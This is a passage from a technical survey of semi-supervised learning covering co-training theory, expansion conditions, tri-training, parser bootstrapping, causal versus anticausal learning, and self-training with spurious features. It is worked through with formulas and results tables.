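With ten equally likely components and 20 labelled pages, the chance that a given component contains no labelled page is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Unlabelled pages help because they join components. Yarowsky's word-sense system can be described the same way. The document containing an ambiguous word is one view, the neighbouring words are the other, and labels spread between uses that share either.

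Labels can't spread if the views are copies of each other, because then each text connects only to itself. The other assumption, conditional independence, rules this out:

P(x₁ | x₂, y) = P(x₁ | y) and P(x₂ | x₁, y) = P(x₂ | y)

In other words, among course pages, the link words give no further information about the words on the page. This is somewhat plausible because one person writes a page and others write the links to it, but Blum and Mitchell point out that it is a very strong assumption. If it holds, only four ways of labelling the data satisfy sufficiency: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative. The unlabelled data alone would then nearly determine the labels.

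### Why one view's errors look random to the other

Suppose a weak link classifier h labels the unlabelled pages, and a page classifier trains on the results. Let α be the share of course pages that h labels negative and β the share of other pages that h labels positive. Under conditional independence, h's errors on course pages are unrelated to the words on those pages. The page classifier's training labels therefore contain random noise, and theorists already knew that many kinds of function can be learned from such labels.

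The noise rates follow from three quantities. Let p now stand for the share of all pages that are course pages, c for the share that h labels positive, and q for the share of those positives that are correct. Then

α = 1 − qc/p

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

Learning is possible when α + β < 1, which holds whenever q > p. So h only needs to make some positive predictions that are right more often than random guesses.

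For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are course pages, and the link classifier labels 160 pages positive, 120 of them correctly. It misses 80 of the 200 course pages, so α = 0.4, and wrongly includes 40 of the 800 others, so β = 0.05. Sufficiency implies that pages with the same text are either all course pages or all other pages. Independence implies that, in a large group of pages with the same text, about 60% will have positive labels if they are course pages and about 5% if they are not. The page classifier can tell these cases apart and label the whole group correctly, even though the link classifier missed 40% of the course pages.

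Real pages rarely have identical text, so the classifier has to generalise from one page to another. For this case, Blum and Mitchell proved that a weak classifier on the first view and enough unlabelled data can reach any desired accuracy, provided the functions of the second view are learnable from randomly mislabelled examples. Standard results assumed the same noise rate in both classes, but switching some labels at random makes the rates equal. In the example, switching 26% of the negative labels to positive gives a noise rate of about 30% in each class, which is still below one half.

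Fitting the noisy labels as closely as possible can produce the wrong classifier. If α is 2/3 and β is 0, only a third of the course pages have positive labels. A classifier that calls every page negative then disagrees with half as many labels as the correct classifier does. The proof avoids this by giving the two classes equal weight. In the experiment, the numbers of positive and negative pages added per round played a similar role. Blum and Mitchell report in an extended version of the paper that the results were sensitive to these numbers.

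The argument fails if the errors depend on the other view. Suppose the 40 wrongly included pages all announce research seminars and are the only pages that contain the word "speaker". Every page with that word now has a positive label, so the page classifier learns that "speaker" indicates a course, and more unlabelled seminar pages only strengthen the mistake. The pair then has the same confirmation bias as a single model that trains on its own labels.

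Sufficiency is easier to relax. The extended version allows the two views to point to different labels, as long as

p₁₁p₀₀ > p₁₀p₀₁

by a reasonable margin. Here p₁₀ is the probability that the first view indicates a positive and the second a negative, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose both views indicate a course on 15% of pages, neither does on 75%, and they conflict in each direction on 5%. The useful part of the signal, 1 − α − β, falls from 0.55 to 0.38 in the example above. The labels are noisier, but the page classifier can still learn from them if independence holds.

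### Agreement as a bound on error

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, noted that this theorem gives no error bound computable from data and has no clear relation to the repeated rounds of the algorithm. They addressed the first problem. If the two views are independent given the label, classifiers on those views can agree more often than chance only if both of their predictions are correlated with the label. Frequent agreement is therefore evidence that both classifiers predict the label.

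Take all the examples to which h₂ gives label i, and let d be the share on which h₁ gives a different label. With a very large sample, the bound is

error of h₁ on class i ≤ d/(1 − 2d)

provided d is below one half for every label. Disagreement of 5% limits the error to 5.6%, and disagreement of 20% limits it to 33%. The full bound adds a term for sampling error, which is larger for more complicated classifiers. It also lets a classifier abstain and counts errors only where it gives an answer, which supports the practice of training on confident labels alone.

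Unlabelled data can't reveal whether both classifiers have swapped "course" and "not a course", but a few labelled pages can. Two classifiers that give every page the same label agree perfectly, and the theorem excludes them by requiring each classifier to assign every label to some pages. But it doesn't exclude classifiers whose views share a misleading cue. Two classifiers that both pick up on seminars would agree very often, and the calculated bound would be low but wrong.

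### Expansion, a weaker condition

Many datasets don't have two separate views. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, Nigam and Ghani (2000) found that algorithms that use a natural, independent split of the features do better than those that ignore it. Where there was no natural split, dividing the features artificially could still beat using them all together. So co-training can be useful without ideal views, though it is hard to predict when. Checking whether each view is sufficient, or whether the views are independent given the label, takes a lot of labelled data, and people use co-training because they have little of it.

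Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Let S₁ be the positive examples that the classifier on the first view confidently recognises, and S₂ those that the classifier on the second view recognises. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for every such pair of sets,

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

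The examples on the left are those where one classifier can label for the other. Without them, co-training would stop, so some condition of this kind is close to necessary. With ε = 0.2, if both classifiers are confident about 10% of the positives and neither is confident about most of the rest, at least 2% of the positives must have exactly one confident classifier.

Independence gives far more than this. If each classifier recognises 10% of the positives and the views are independent, both recognise 1% of the positives and exactly one recognises another 18%. A single round is then enough in principle, because even a small confident set from one view gives the other view's classifier a random sample of the whole class. Abney's earlier condition, weak dependence, also makes one round sufficient. Under expansion alone, confidence may have to spread gradually, which is how Balcan and colleagues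 explain why practical co-training runs for many rounds.

In one of their examples, the data fall into clusters in each view, such as pages with similar text and links with similar wording. Each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other, so the views are far from independent. But the label on one page can spread to three clusters in the other view, and from those to further clusters in the first. If the connections have no bottleneck, the label eventually reaches the whole class. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

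The tradeoff is a stronger assumption about the classifiers, which must never be confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues simulated what happens without this assumption. They created 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, connected each cluster to three in the other view, and let between 0.1% and 10% of the connections cross to the wrong class. Correct labels spread exponentially at first, and wrong labels did too after a delay. Accuracy rose until the share of positives found and the share of negatives wrongly labeled positive added up to roughly 1, and then fell. More rounds can therefore make a co-trained classifier worse even if all its initial labels were correct.

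### Expansion within a single view

Systems such as FixMatch have one network instead of two, but they train it to give the same answer for differently distorted copies of an image. In 2021, Wei, Shen and colleagues used expansion to analyse this kind of training in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two images neighbours if a distorted copy of one can closely match a distorted copy of the other. With N(S) for the neighbours of a set S, and Pᵢ for probability within class i, their condition is

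Pᵢ(N(S)) ≥ min{c × Pᵢ(S), 1}

for every sufficiently small set S and some factor c > 1.

In the simplest case, the student network gives neighbours exactly the same label. If it mislabels a small set of duck photographs, it must also mislabel their neighbours, which make up at least c times as much of the class, so the small set can't contain all its mistakes. It therefore gets either no ducks wrong or a great many. If most of the pseudo-labels are right, getting a great many wrong would conflict with most of them, so training favours the correct solution.

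Real networks are not perfectly consistent, and distortions sometimes change what an image shows. Let μ be the share of images whose true class some allowed distortion changes. For a student that minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency between distorted copies, the bound is

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

It requires c to exceed 3 and the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class. If c = 5, μ = 0 and the teacher is wrong on 10% of images, the student is wrong on at most 5%. If μ is 0.5% instead, the limit rises to 6.25%.

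Whether a class expands depends on the distortions. The usual ones don't replace a forest with a lake, so ducks in forests may have few neighbours outside their own group. If so, that group hardly expands, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

### Two parsers teaching each other

In *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets*, Steedman, Osborne and colleagues (2003) applied co-training to two parsers that represented the same sentences differently. The Collins parser modelled relations between the main words of phrases, while the LTAG parser assembled larger fragments of sentence structure, so each could produce combinations that were new to the other. In every round, each parser passed its 20 most probable parses to the other.

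The table gives the Collins parser's f-score on unseen *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The Brown corpus contains American English from sources other than newswire.

| Hand-parsed sentences | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from the *Journal* | Self-training | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| 500 from the *Journal* | Co-training | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| 1,000 from the *Journal* | Co-training | 78.6 | 79.0 |
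| 1,000 from Brown | Co-training | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| 1,000 from Brown and 100 from the *Journal* | Co-training | 75.4 | 78.2 |

Co-training raised the parser's score by 2.5 points when the parser started with 500 *Journal* sentences, but by only 0.4 when it started with 1,000. Steedman and colleagues think that a parser with very little training data fails mainly because it hasn't seen enough constructions, which a second parser can supply. Hand-parsing 500 more sentences raised the score further, by 4.2 points. Co-training also helped a parser adapt to a new kind of text. With the Brown sentences, most of the improvement on development data came in the first five rounds, which suggests that the parser was picking up the *Journal*'s vocabulary.

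When the run with 500 sentences was followed for longer, its score levelled off after about 80 rounds and then began to fall, probably because wrong parses accumulated, much as in Balcan and colleagues' simulation.

Both methods added the same number of sentences per round, so the comparison with self-training is fair in that respect. But the small batches were a major reason self-training failed here, as Reichart and Rappoport later concluded. The comparison therefore shows that a second parser helped under those conditions, but not whether co-training would beat self-training done well.

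Wang (2008), in *Weakly Supervised Training for Parsing Mandarin Broadcast Transcripts*, compared the two methods on Chinese, starting with two parsers, a small hand-parsed set and a large collection of unlabelled text. Co-training again did better than self-training, and the difference was significant. Both methods improved on a parser trained only on newswire.

The usual rule is to choose the examples the teacher is surest about. Steedman, Hwa and colleagues (2003), in *Example Selection for Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers*, asked whether choosing sentences that the student finds difficult would be better. They started with 1,000 hand-parsed sentences and about 38,000 unlabelled ones. To separate the choice of sentences from the problem of judging parses, they first scored every parse against a hand-made one. One rule accepted only parses with an f-score of at least 90, while another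 accepted any parse that scored at least 10 points higher than the student's own. The second rule produced the better parser, even though its training labels were only about 80% accurate, compared with about 95% for the first.

The advantage remained when the parsers had to rely on their own probabilities. Choosing parses that the teacher rated highly gave labels about 85% accurate but no lasting improvement. Two rules that also accounted for the student's difficulty gave labels about 75% accurate and raised the f-score by about 1 point. This fits the expansion condition, in which progress comes from examples that only one classifier can handle. But co-training can tolerate only so many extra errors, and these experiments don't establish the limit for other tasks.

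### Tri-training

In 2005, Zhou and Li proposed *Tri-Training*, a version of co-training that needs neither separate views nor different kinds of classifier. It starts by training three classifiers on random resamples of the labelled data. When two of them agree on an unlabelled example, their shared label can be added to the training set of the third. Each classifier is retrained this way in turn, and the final prediction is a majority vote.

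Co-training tests a label by whether the two classifiers agree, rather than by how confident one classifier is. Suppose two classifiers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they always make the same mistakes, the labels they agree on are still right only 80% of the time.

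Zhou and Li limit the damage by accepting new labels only if the pair's estimated error rate has fallen since the previous round, and by enough to reduce the expected number of wrong labels. They estimate the error rate on the original labelled examples, which the classifiers also trained on, so the estimate can be too low. Resampling also doesn't remove a correlation that is present throughout the labelled data. If one hospital's boilerplate predicts the diagnosis in the full set of notes, it will do so in almost every resample, and all three classifiers can learn to rely on it.

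## When unlabelled inputs say anything about labels: the argument from causal direction

Self-training and co-training work on some tasks and fail on others. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed an explanation based on the task rather than the algorithm. Unlabelled inputs should help when the label causes the input, or when something else causes both, but not when the input causes the label.

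Causal learning predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal learning predicts a cause from its effect. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) give an example of each in the chapter *Connections to Machine Learning, I*. Ribosomes in a cell read messenger RNA (mRNA) and build the protein it encodes, so predicting the protein from the mRNA is causal learning. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the model predicts which digit the writer intended from the image that this intention produced.

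### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Unlabelled inputs are samples from P(X), so collecting more of them improves the estimate of P(X).
2. Predicting labels requires P(Y | X). Unlabelled inputs can therefore improve the estimate of P(Y | X) only if P(X) carries information about it.
3. The distribution of a cause carries no information about how the cause produces its effect. This is the principle of independent causal mechanisms.
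4. If X causes Y and they have no common cause, P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y | X) is the mechanism. By step 3, unlabelled inputs are then no help in estimating P(Y | X).
5. If Y causes X, the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X | Y). The two distributions in step 2 both depend on these parts, so they can carry information about each other:

P(X) = Σ_y P(y) P(X | y)

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

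Step 3 does not mean that X and Y are statistically independent, since nobody could then predict one from the other. It means that knowing one distribution doesn't help to describe the other. Researchers often formalise this with Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that computes something. For a cause C and an effect E,

K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C))

up to a constant, so describing the two parts together saves nothing.

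Suppose a post office charges extra for letters over 100 grams. The input (weight) causes the label (price). Someone who weighs a million letters without seeing any prices learns how weights are distributed but nothing about where the threshold is. Now suppose a sensor reports a signal that is either 0 or 1, plus a little random noise. Here the label (the signal) causes the input (the reading). The readings form one cluster around 0 and another around 1, and the gap between them shows roughly where to put the boundary. A few labelled readings are enough to tell which cluster has which label. In this case the cluster assumption, that inputs in one dense group share a label, follows from how the data were generated.

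The conclusion depends on step 3, which is an assumption about the world. The post office might have chosen 100 grams because few letters weigh about that much, in which case a gap in the weights would be a clue to the threshold. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that some mechanisms may have evolved together in this way. They also point out that a hidden common cause of X and Y can make P(X) informative about P(Y | X), which is why Schölkopf and colleagues group confounded tasks with anticausal ones. Even on those tasks, step 5 only makes it possible for unlabelled data to help, because an algorithm still has to assume the right connection between P(X) and P(Y | X).

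Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, derive step 4 from Bayes' rule. Let θ describe the distribution of the causes and ψ the mechanism, and let D be the labelled data and Dₓ the unlabelled causes. If the learner's initial beliefs about θ and ψ are independent, then after seeing the data

p(θ, ψ | D, Dₓ) = p(θ | D, Dₓ) × p(ψ | D)

The unlabelled data affect only the beliefs about θ.

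If the learner's initial beliefs about the causes and the mechanism are correlated, unlabelled causes change its beliefs about the mechanism. In one of Geiger and Kern's examples, the effect is the cause plus noise. The average cause is θ and the average noise is ψ. The learner initially expects both to be about 0, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.75. If it then sees unlimited causes but no effects, and learns that θ = 1, it expects ψ to be 0.75, with a variance of 0.44. This added confidence comes entirely from the assumed correlation. When Geiger and Kern simulated data in which θ and ψ were unrelated, learners with correlated beliefs learned the mechanism more slowly if they also saw unlabelled causes. An algorithm that always puts its boundary in a gap in the inputs makes a similar assumption, so on a causal task it could do worse than one that ignores the unlabelled data.

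Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculated how fast a model's excess risk falls as it learns from m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. Excess risk is how far the expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. In causal learning, the unlabelled inputs contribute nothing, and excess risk falls in proportion to 1/m if P(Y | X) is the same in source and target. In anticausal learning, it typically falls in proportion to 1/n. These rates assume that the analyst already knows the general form of the distributions, such as two bell curves with unknown centres.

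### Filling in a curve

Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, proved the asymmetry for a simple problem. The cause and the effect are both numbers between 0 and 1, and E = g(C) for some increasing function g, without noise. A learner sees a few pairs and has to fill in the values between them. Janzing and Schölkopf express the independence of cause and mechanism as a covariance of zero between the slope of g and the density of the causes:

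Cov[g′, p_C] = 0

In other words, g is no steeper on average where causes are common than where they are rare. They show that, unless g is the straight line E = C, the same is not true in reverse:

Cov[(g⁻¹)′, p_E] > 0

Where g is nearly flat, it maps many causes to a narrow range of effects, so the effects are dense there and the inverse function is steep. A learner predicting causes from effects can therefore take a dense region of unlabelled effects as a sign that the inverse function is steep there.

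For example, suppose the causes are evenly spread, and g has a slope of 0.5 up to C = 0.5 and 1.5 after that. The lower half of the causes then produce effects below 0.25. A learner who knows only the endpoints and draws a straight line between them will guess that an effect of 0.25 came from a cause of 0.25. If the learner also has many unlabelled effects and knows that the causes are evenly spread, it can see that half the effects are below 0.25 and infer that the cause was 0.5. Unlabelled causes would not help a learner predict effects, because they would be evenly spread whatever the shape of g.

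Usually the causes are not evenly spread, so a dense region of effects may be due to the causes, to g, or to both. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore correct the straight-line guess by an adjustable amount s. If f is the function from input to label, the total loss over an unlimited series of predictions is

Var(f′) − 2s Cov[f′, p_X] + s² Var(p_X)

The first term is the loss from straight lines alone. In causal learning the covariance is zero, so the correction can only add to the loss. In anticausal learning the covariance is positive, so a small enough correction reduces the loss.

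The proof uses a specially weighted squared error, and it guarantees an improvement only in the total, not after any particular number of examples. The learner must also estimate the best value of s. Janzing and Schölkopf call their notion of independence rather simplistic, and few real causal relations are free of noise.

### Risk factors and symptoms

Many prediction tasks use both causes and effects of the label. A doctor may diagnose a disease from risk factors, such as age and smoking, and from symptoms. With R for the risk factors and S for the symptoms, von Kügelgen and colleagues split the joint distribution into independent mechanisms:

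P(R, S, Y) = P(R) × P(Y | R) × P(S | R, Y)

P(R) carries no information about the other two factors. Unlabelled patients can therefore provide information about the diagnosis only through P(S | R), the way symptoms vary among patients with the same risk factors. They are no help when the inputs are only risk factors. When the inputs are only symptoms, the problem becomes ordinary anticausal learning.

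They therefore replace the cluster assumption with a conditional cluster assumption, under which points in the same cluster of S given R share a label. Suppose a clinic's patients are all about 30 or about 70 years old. A blood marker (S) equals half the patient's age (R) in healthy people and is 10 units higher in sick people, so it is about 15 or 25 in the younger group and 35 or 45 in the older one. The widest gap in the data is between young and old, and an ordinary clustering method may put its boundary there. Among patients of the same age, though, the gap in the marker separates the healthy from the sick. In a similar example, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that standard methods can get almost half the labels wrong.

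Their conditional self-learning algorithm fits one curve per class to predict effects from causes. It then finds the unlabelled point closest to either curve, gives it that curve's label, refits the curve and repeats. They tested it on two medical datasets, with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients in each of 100 runs. The table shows average accuracy on the unlabelled patients. The gap-seeking method is a transductive support vector machine, which looks for a wide gap in the labelled and unlabelled inputs combined.

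| Method | Uses unlabelled patients | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Model of causes and effects | No | 66.9% | 55.0% |
| Conditional self-learning | Yes | 65.9% | 71.9% |
| Gap-seeking method | Yes | 60.2% | 74.6% |

Conditional self-learning was the only method using unlabelled data that beat logistic regression on both medical datasets and all three synthetic ones. But on diabetes, a model with the same causal structure did slightly better than conditional self-learning without using unlabelled patients, so the structure may explain the gain over logistic regression. On heart disease, unlabelled patients made a large difference, but the ordinary gap-seeking method did even better than conditional self-learning. The results are encouraging for the causal approach, but they don't show that it is generally the best way to use unlabelled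 data.

The method also requires someone to sort the inputs into causes and effects of the label. If the causes affect the effects only through the label, the two sets are conditionally independent given the label, as in co-training theory. Moore, Shim and colleagues extend the approach to more flexible causal graphs in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025). They use unlabelled data to help learn a model of how the variables arise, then train a classifier on synthetic labelled examples generated from that model. They report that this works on both simulated and real data.

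### Lower error without knowing more about the mechanism

Unlabelled inputs can reduce a model's average error even in causal learning, because they show which inputs are common. Peters and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose exactly one of four machine settings produces faulty parts, each setting is equally likely to be the culprit, and the learner has to name one. The factory uses the settings for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its parts. If the learner names setting j and the culprit is a different setting i, the predictions are wrong for all parts made with either, a share of p(i) + p(j). With m settings, the expected error is

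(m − 2)/m × p(j) + 1/m

Naming the most common setting gives an expected error of 45% and naming the rarest gives 30%, although the learner has a one-in-four chance of being right either way. The usage figures contain no information about which setting is faulty, but they show which wrong guess would cause the least error.

Unlabelled inputs also help when a model is too simple for the task. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, but unlabelled inputs show where a close fit matters most.

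Unlabelled inputs can also help a model learn useful features. Geiger and Kern note that speech and language systems often learn features first and then learn to predict labels from them. Unlabelled recordings or text can improve these features even when the input causes the label. The argument from causal direction therefore limits what an ideal learner could find out about the mechanism from unlabelled inputs, but it doesn't rule out practical gains for a real model with few labels.

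### Evidence from older benchmarks

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the hypothesis by re-analysing results from three other studies. One study had applied self-training with six kinds of classifier to 26 small datasets, only three of which Schölkopf and colleagues judged to be causal. Self-training did not significantly reduce the error on those three, but it helped on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets. Another study compared methods on eight datasets, only one of them causal.

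The third study covered regression, where the label is a number. Before analysing the results, Schölkopf and colleagues classified seven of its 31 datasets as anticausal and nine as causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value the test can give for seven datasets), but they found no significant improvement on the causal ones (p = 0.65).

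With nine datasets, a small benefit could easily go unnoticed, and Schölkopf and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed from each other. They also call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if even one input was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it.

### Description lengths and a cipher

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* extends the tests to language. Jin and colleagues call one half of a training pair the cause if someone produced the other half from it. They class parsing as causal, because annotators draw the tree after reading the sentence, and sentiment analysis of reviews as anticausal, because the writer's opinion produces the text. Question answering can be either, because in some datasets people wrote questions to fit an answer they had already seen, and in others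 they answered existing questions.

If the principle of independent mechanisms holds for text, describing the cause first and then the effect should take fewer bits than the reverse. The minimum number of bits, called the Kolmogorov complexity, can't be computed, so Jin and colleagues estimated it with neural networks. They trained a network on a small part of the data, counted the bits required to encode the next part using its predictions, and repeated this with more and more data. An outcome that the network gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

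They used translations for which they could identify the original language. The table gives the total length in thousands of bits.

| Original and translation | Original first | Translation first |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish to English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English to French | 524 | 590 |
| French to English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish to French | 759 | 811 |
| French to Spanish | 721 | 761 |

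Encoding the original text first gave a shorter encoding in five of the six datasets. A fair coin gives at least five heads in six tosses 11% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The results for English with Spanish and for Spanish with French are stronger evidence, because the shorter order switched when the original language did, which makes it unlikely that one language was just easier to encode first. For English with French, however, starting with English was shorter whichever language was the original. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small datasets, or the grammar and meaning shared by the two texts, may explain this exception.

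They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" became "uryyb". Doing this twice restores the original, so the two sides are symmetrical. They chose one side as the effect and corrupted it by masking, shuffling, shifting and inserting text, each with a probability of 5%. They trained networks to translate in each direction, with and without an extra task of restoring corrupted text. BLEU measures the overlap between a system's output and the correct text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

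| Cause and effect | Prediction | BLEU with labelled pairs only | Gain from unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English to cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher to English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher to English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The anticausal networks started with lower scores and so had more room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they finished at about 46 while the causal ones finished at about 21. The noise also favours the anticausal direction. A causal network has to predict corrupted text, and which words the noise will mask or shuffle can't be predicted. An anticausal network turns corrupted text into clean text, which is close to the extra training task. The large gap may therefore reflect the choice of noise and training task as much as any general difference between causes and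 effects.

### The meta-study and the parsers

Jin and colleagues then collected published results for self-training, co-training and other uses of unlabelled data in language processing. Across 55 results on causal tasks, the average gain was 0.04 points, with a standard deviation of 4.23. Across 50 results on anticausal tasks, it was 1.70 points, with a standard deviation of 2.05. The difference between the averages was significant (p = 0.011).

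An average near zero fits the theory, but individual causal results often differed from that average by several points. Losses are easy to explain, since an algorithm that assumes a false connection between P(X) and P(Y | X) can do harm. Large gains are harder to reconcile with the theory and need another explanation, such as confounding or better features. The average is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −1.1 to 1.2 points, so the data are compatible with an average gain of a full point on causal tasks. Even this interval treats the results as independent, although results that share a dataset or a method are not.

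Selection bias is another concern, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers are more likely to publish gains than failures. This would not create a difference between the two averages if it inflated both equally, but it could if researchers put more effort into making unlabelled data work for sentiment analysis than for parsing.

Parsing is the clearest problem for the theory. Jin and colleagues class it as causal, yet McClosky's team improved their parsers with self-training even when they already had the full treebank. Jin and colleagues also cite Reichart and Rappoport among papers that reported negative results. This is misleading, because that paper mainly found that self-training halved the number of hand-parsed sentences needed to reach a given score. Its negative result came from repeating the small-batch procedure of Steedman's team. The citation comes from a review of earlier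 work, so it doesn't show how the meta-study counted the paper.

These gains could fit the theory if parsing is confounded. A language's grammar shapes both the sentences people write and the trees linguists draw for them. Unlabelled sentences would then carry information about the trees, even though each tree came after its sentence. This is plausible, but a similar argument applies to most labels that people assign. In the hospital corpus, a patient's condition influenced the note, and medical students later labelled the condition from the note. The task is anticausal if Y is the condition and looks causal if Y is the students' label. But the students had learned to recognise the condition from how doctors describe it, so their way of labelling was hardly independent of the notes.

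The theory no longer predicts much if researchers can reclassify a causal task as confounded whenever unlabelled data help. They need to classify each task before they see the results, as Schölkopf and colleagues did for the regression datasets. This can be difficult even for standard tasks, because the causal direction is not always evident in advance. Jin's doctoral thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024), includes later work on sentiment analysis as one such case.

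### The opposite pattern for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation adjusts a model trained on source data to work better on target data. Jin and colleagues studied a version in which the model also gets a few labelled target examples. They expected domain adaptation to work better for causal tasks, because a change in the distribution of a cause should leave the mechanism P(Y | X) unchanged, so the source labels would still be informative. In anticausal tasks, P(X) and P(Y | X) can change together.

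The published results fit this expectation. The average gain over a model without adaptation was 5.18 points in 22 causal results (standard deviation 6.57) and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (standard deviation 1.79), with p = 0.023. Unlabelled data gave the larger gains on anticausal tasks, so it is hard to explain both comparisons by one group of tasks being easier to improve.

The theory less clearly predicts a larger gain from adaptation. If P(Y | X) stays the same, a good source model may already work on the target data and leave little to gain. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that it might still need adjusting, because a model trained on limited data tends to fit well where source inputs are common, and target inputs may be common elsewhere. The gain therefore depends on how badly the source model fits the target inputs, as well as on causal direction.

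### Better estimates that still use a spurious feature

All of this concerns how well a model can estimate P(Y | X), and a good estimate uses spurious features. In the restaurant reviews from the first section, with α = 0.8, a review that mentions sushi is negative 90% of the time. Suppose a classifier trained on few labels estimates this probability at 70%, and unlabelled reviews help it reach the correct 90%. Its predictions improve on reviews from the same source, but it also relies more on the word "sushi". If α then changes to −0.8, the 90% estimate leads to larger errors than the 70% estimate would have.

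Causal direction also does not separate the core features from the spurious ones. In the hospital graph, Y → X ← Z, the diagnosis and the hospital both cause the text, so P(X) carries information about both. The clearest groups among the unlabelled notes may correspond to hospitals, as in the earlier example of the two templates. Whether a classifier groups notes by diagnosis or by hospital depends on its labelled notes and on whether diagnosis and hospital are still correlated in the unlabelled ones.

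## When self-training stops using a spurious feature and when it uses it more

Suppose a classifier has learned to predict diagnoses partly from a hospital's boilerplate, and its users then self-train it on unlabelled notes in which the boilerplate is unrelated to the diagnosis. With no true labels to correct them, the classifier's pseudo-labels still depend partly on the boilerplate, so after training on them the classifier could keep relying on it. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* proves that, under certain conditions, self-training removes this reliance. Chen, Wei and colleagues also describe cases where self-training increases it.

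### The model and the theorem

In their model, an input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂, each of which can be a list of numbers. The label y is 1 or −1. The classifier computes a score

s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and predicts the sign of s. In the source data x₂ goes with the label, so training leaves some weight on it. In the target data x₂ follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of both x₁ and y. A classifier for the target data should therefore have w₂ = 0, but the algorithm doesn't know which features are spurious.

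Starting from the source classifier, the algorithm uses gradient descent to reduce the average of

exp(−|s|)

over unlabelled target inputs. This loss is 1 when the score is zero and close to 0 when the classifier is confident. It stays within a constant factor of the entropy, which is harder to analyse. After each step the algorithm rescales the weights to a total length of 1. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by multiplying every weight by ten, which changes no prediction.

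Pseudo-labelling gives each input the label ŷ = sign(s) and then minimises exp(−ŷs). At the weights that produced the labels, ŷs equals |s|, so this loss has the same value and gradient as the entropy minimisation loss. If the algorithm relabels the data after every step, the two methods therefore produce the same weights at every step. They can differ when a student model trains for many steps on old labels, as in most practical systems. In one simulation, though, pseudo-labelling with 50 passes over the data per round closely tracked entropy minimisation, and both reduced the weights on two spurious features from 0.33 to 0.

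The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Separated classes.** Some classifier that ignores x₂ separates the target data well. The core features form groups that each have a single peak and are neither too wide nor too narrow.
- **A decent start.** The source classifier has a low average loss on the target data, and its core weights w₁ have a length of at least 1/2.
- **Limited use of the spurious part.** The term w₂·x₂ has a small standard deviation σ across the target data. With the constant that Chen and colleagues suggest, σ can be at most about 0.17 at the start.

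Self-training then shrinks the length of w₂ below any chosen value ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The number of unlabelled examples it needs grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires 16 times as many examples.

The theorem does not bound the final error rate. Its condition on the starting classifier concerns the loss, which measures confidence and does not use true labels. A second theorem covers the simpler case of a single core feature with one bell curve per class. It shows that if the source classifier's actual error is below a certain limit, self-training reaches the best possible classifier.

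### Why the spurious weight shrinks or grows

For inputs that share the same core features, the core part of the score is a fixed number, μ = w₁·x₁, and the spurious part adds a spread of σ around it. The table gives the average loss.

| Core margin | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| μ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

At μ = 3, moving half the scores down to 2 and half up to 4 would give losses of 0.135 and 0.018, which average 0.077. Moving scores down raises the loss more than moving them up lowers it. Gradient descent therefore reduces the spread, which it can do by shrinking w₂. At μ = 0, a move in either direction makes the classifier more confident and lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases w₂.

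The point where the effect reverses comes from differentiating the average loss:

d(average loss)/dσ = σ × (average loss − 2 × density of scores at zero)

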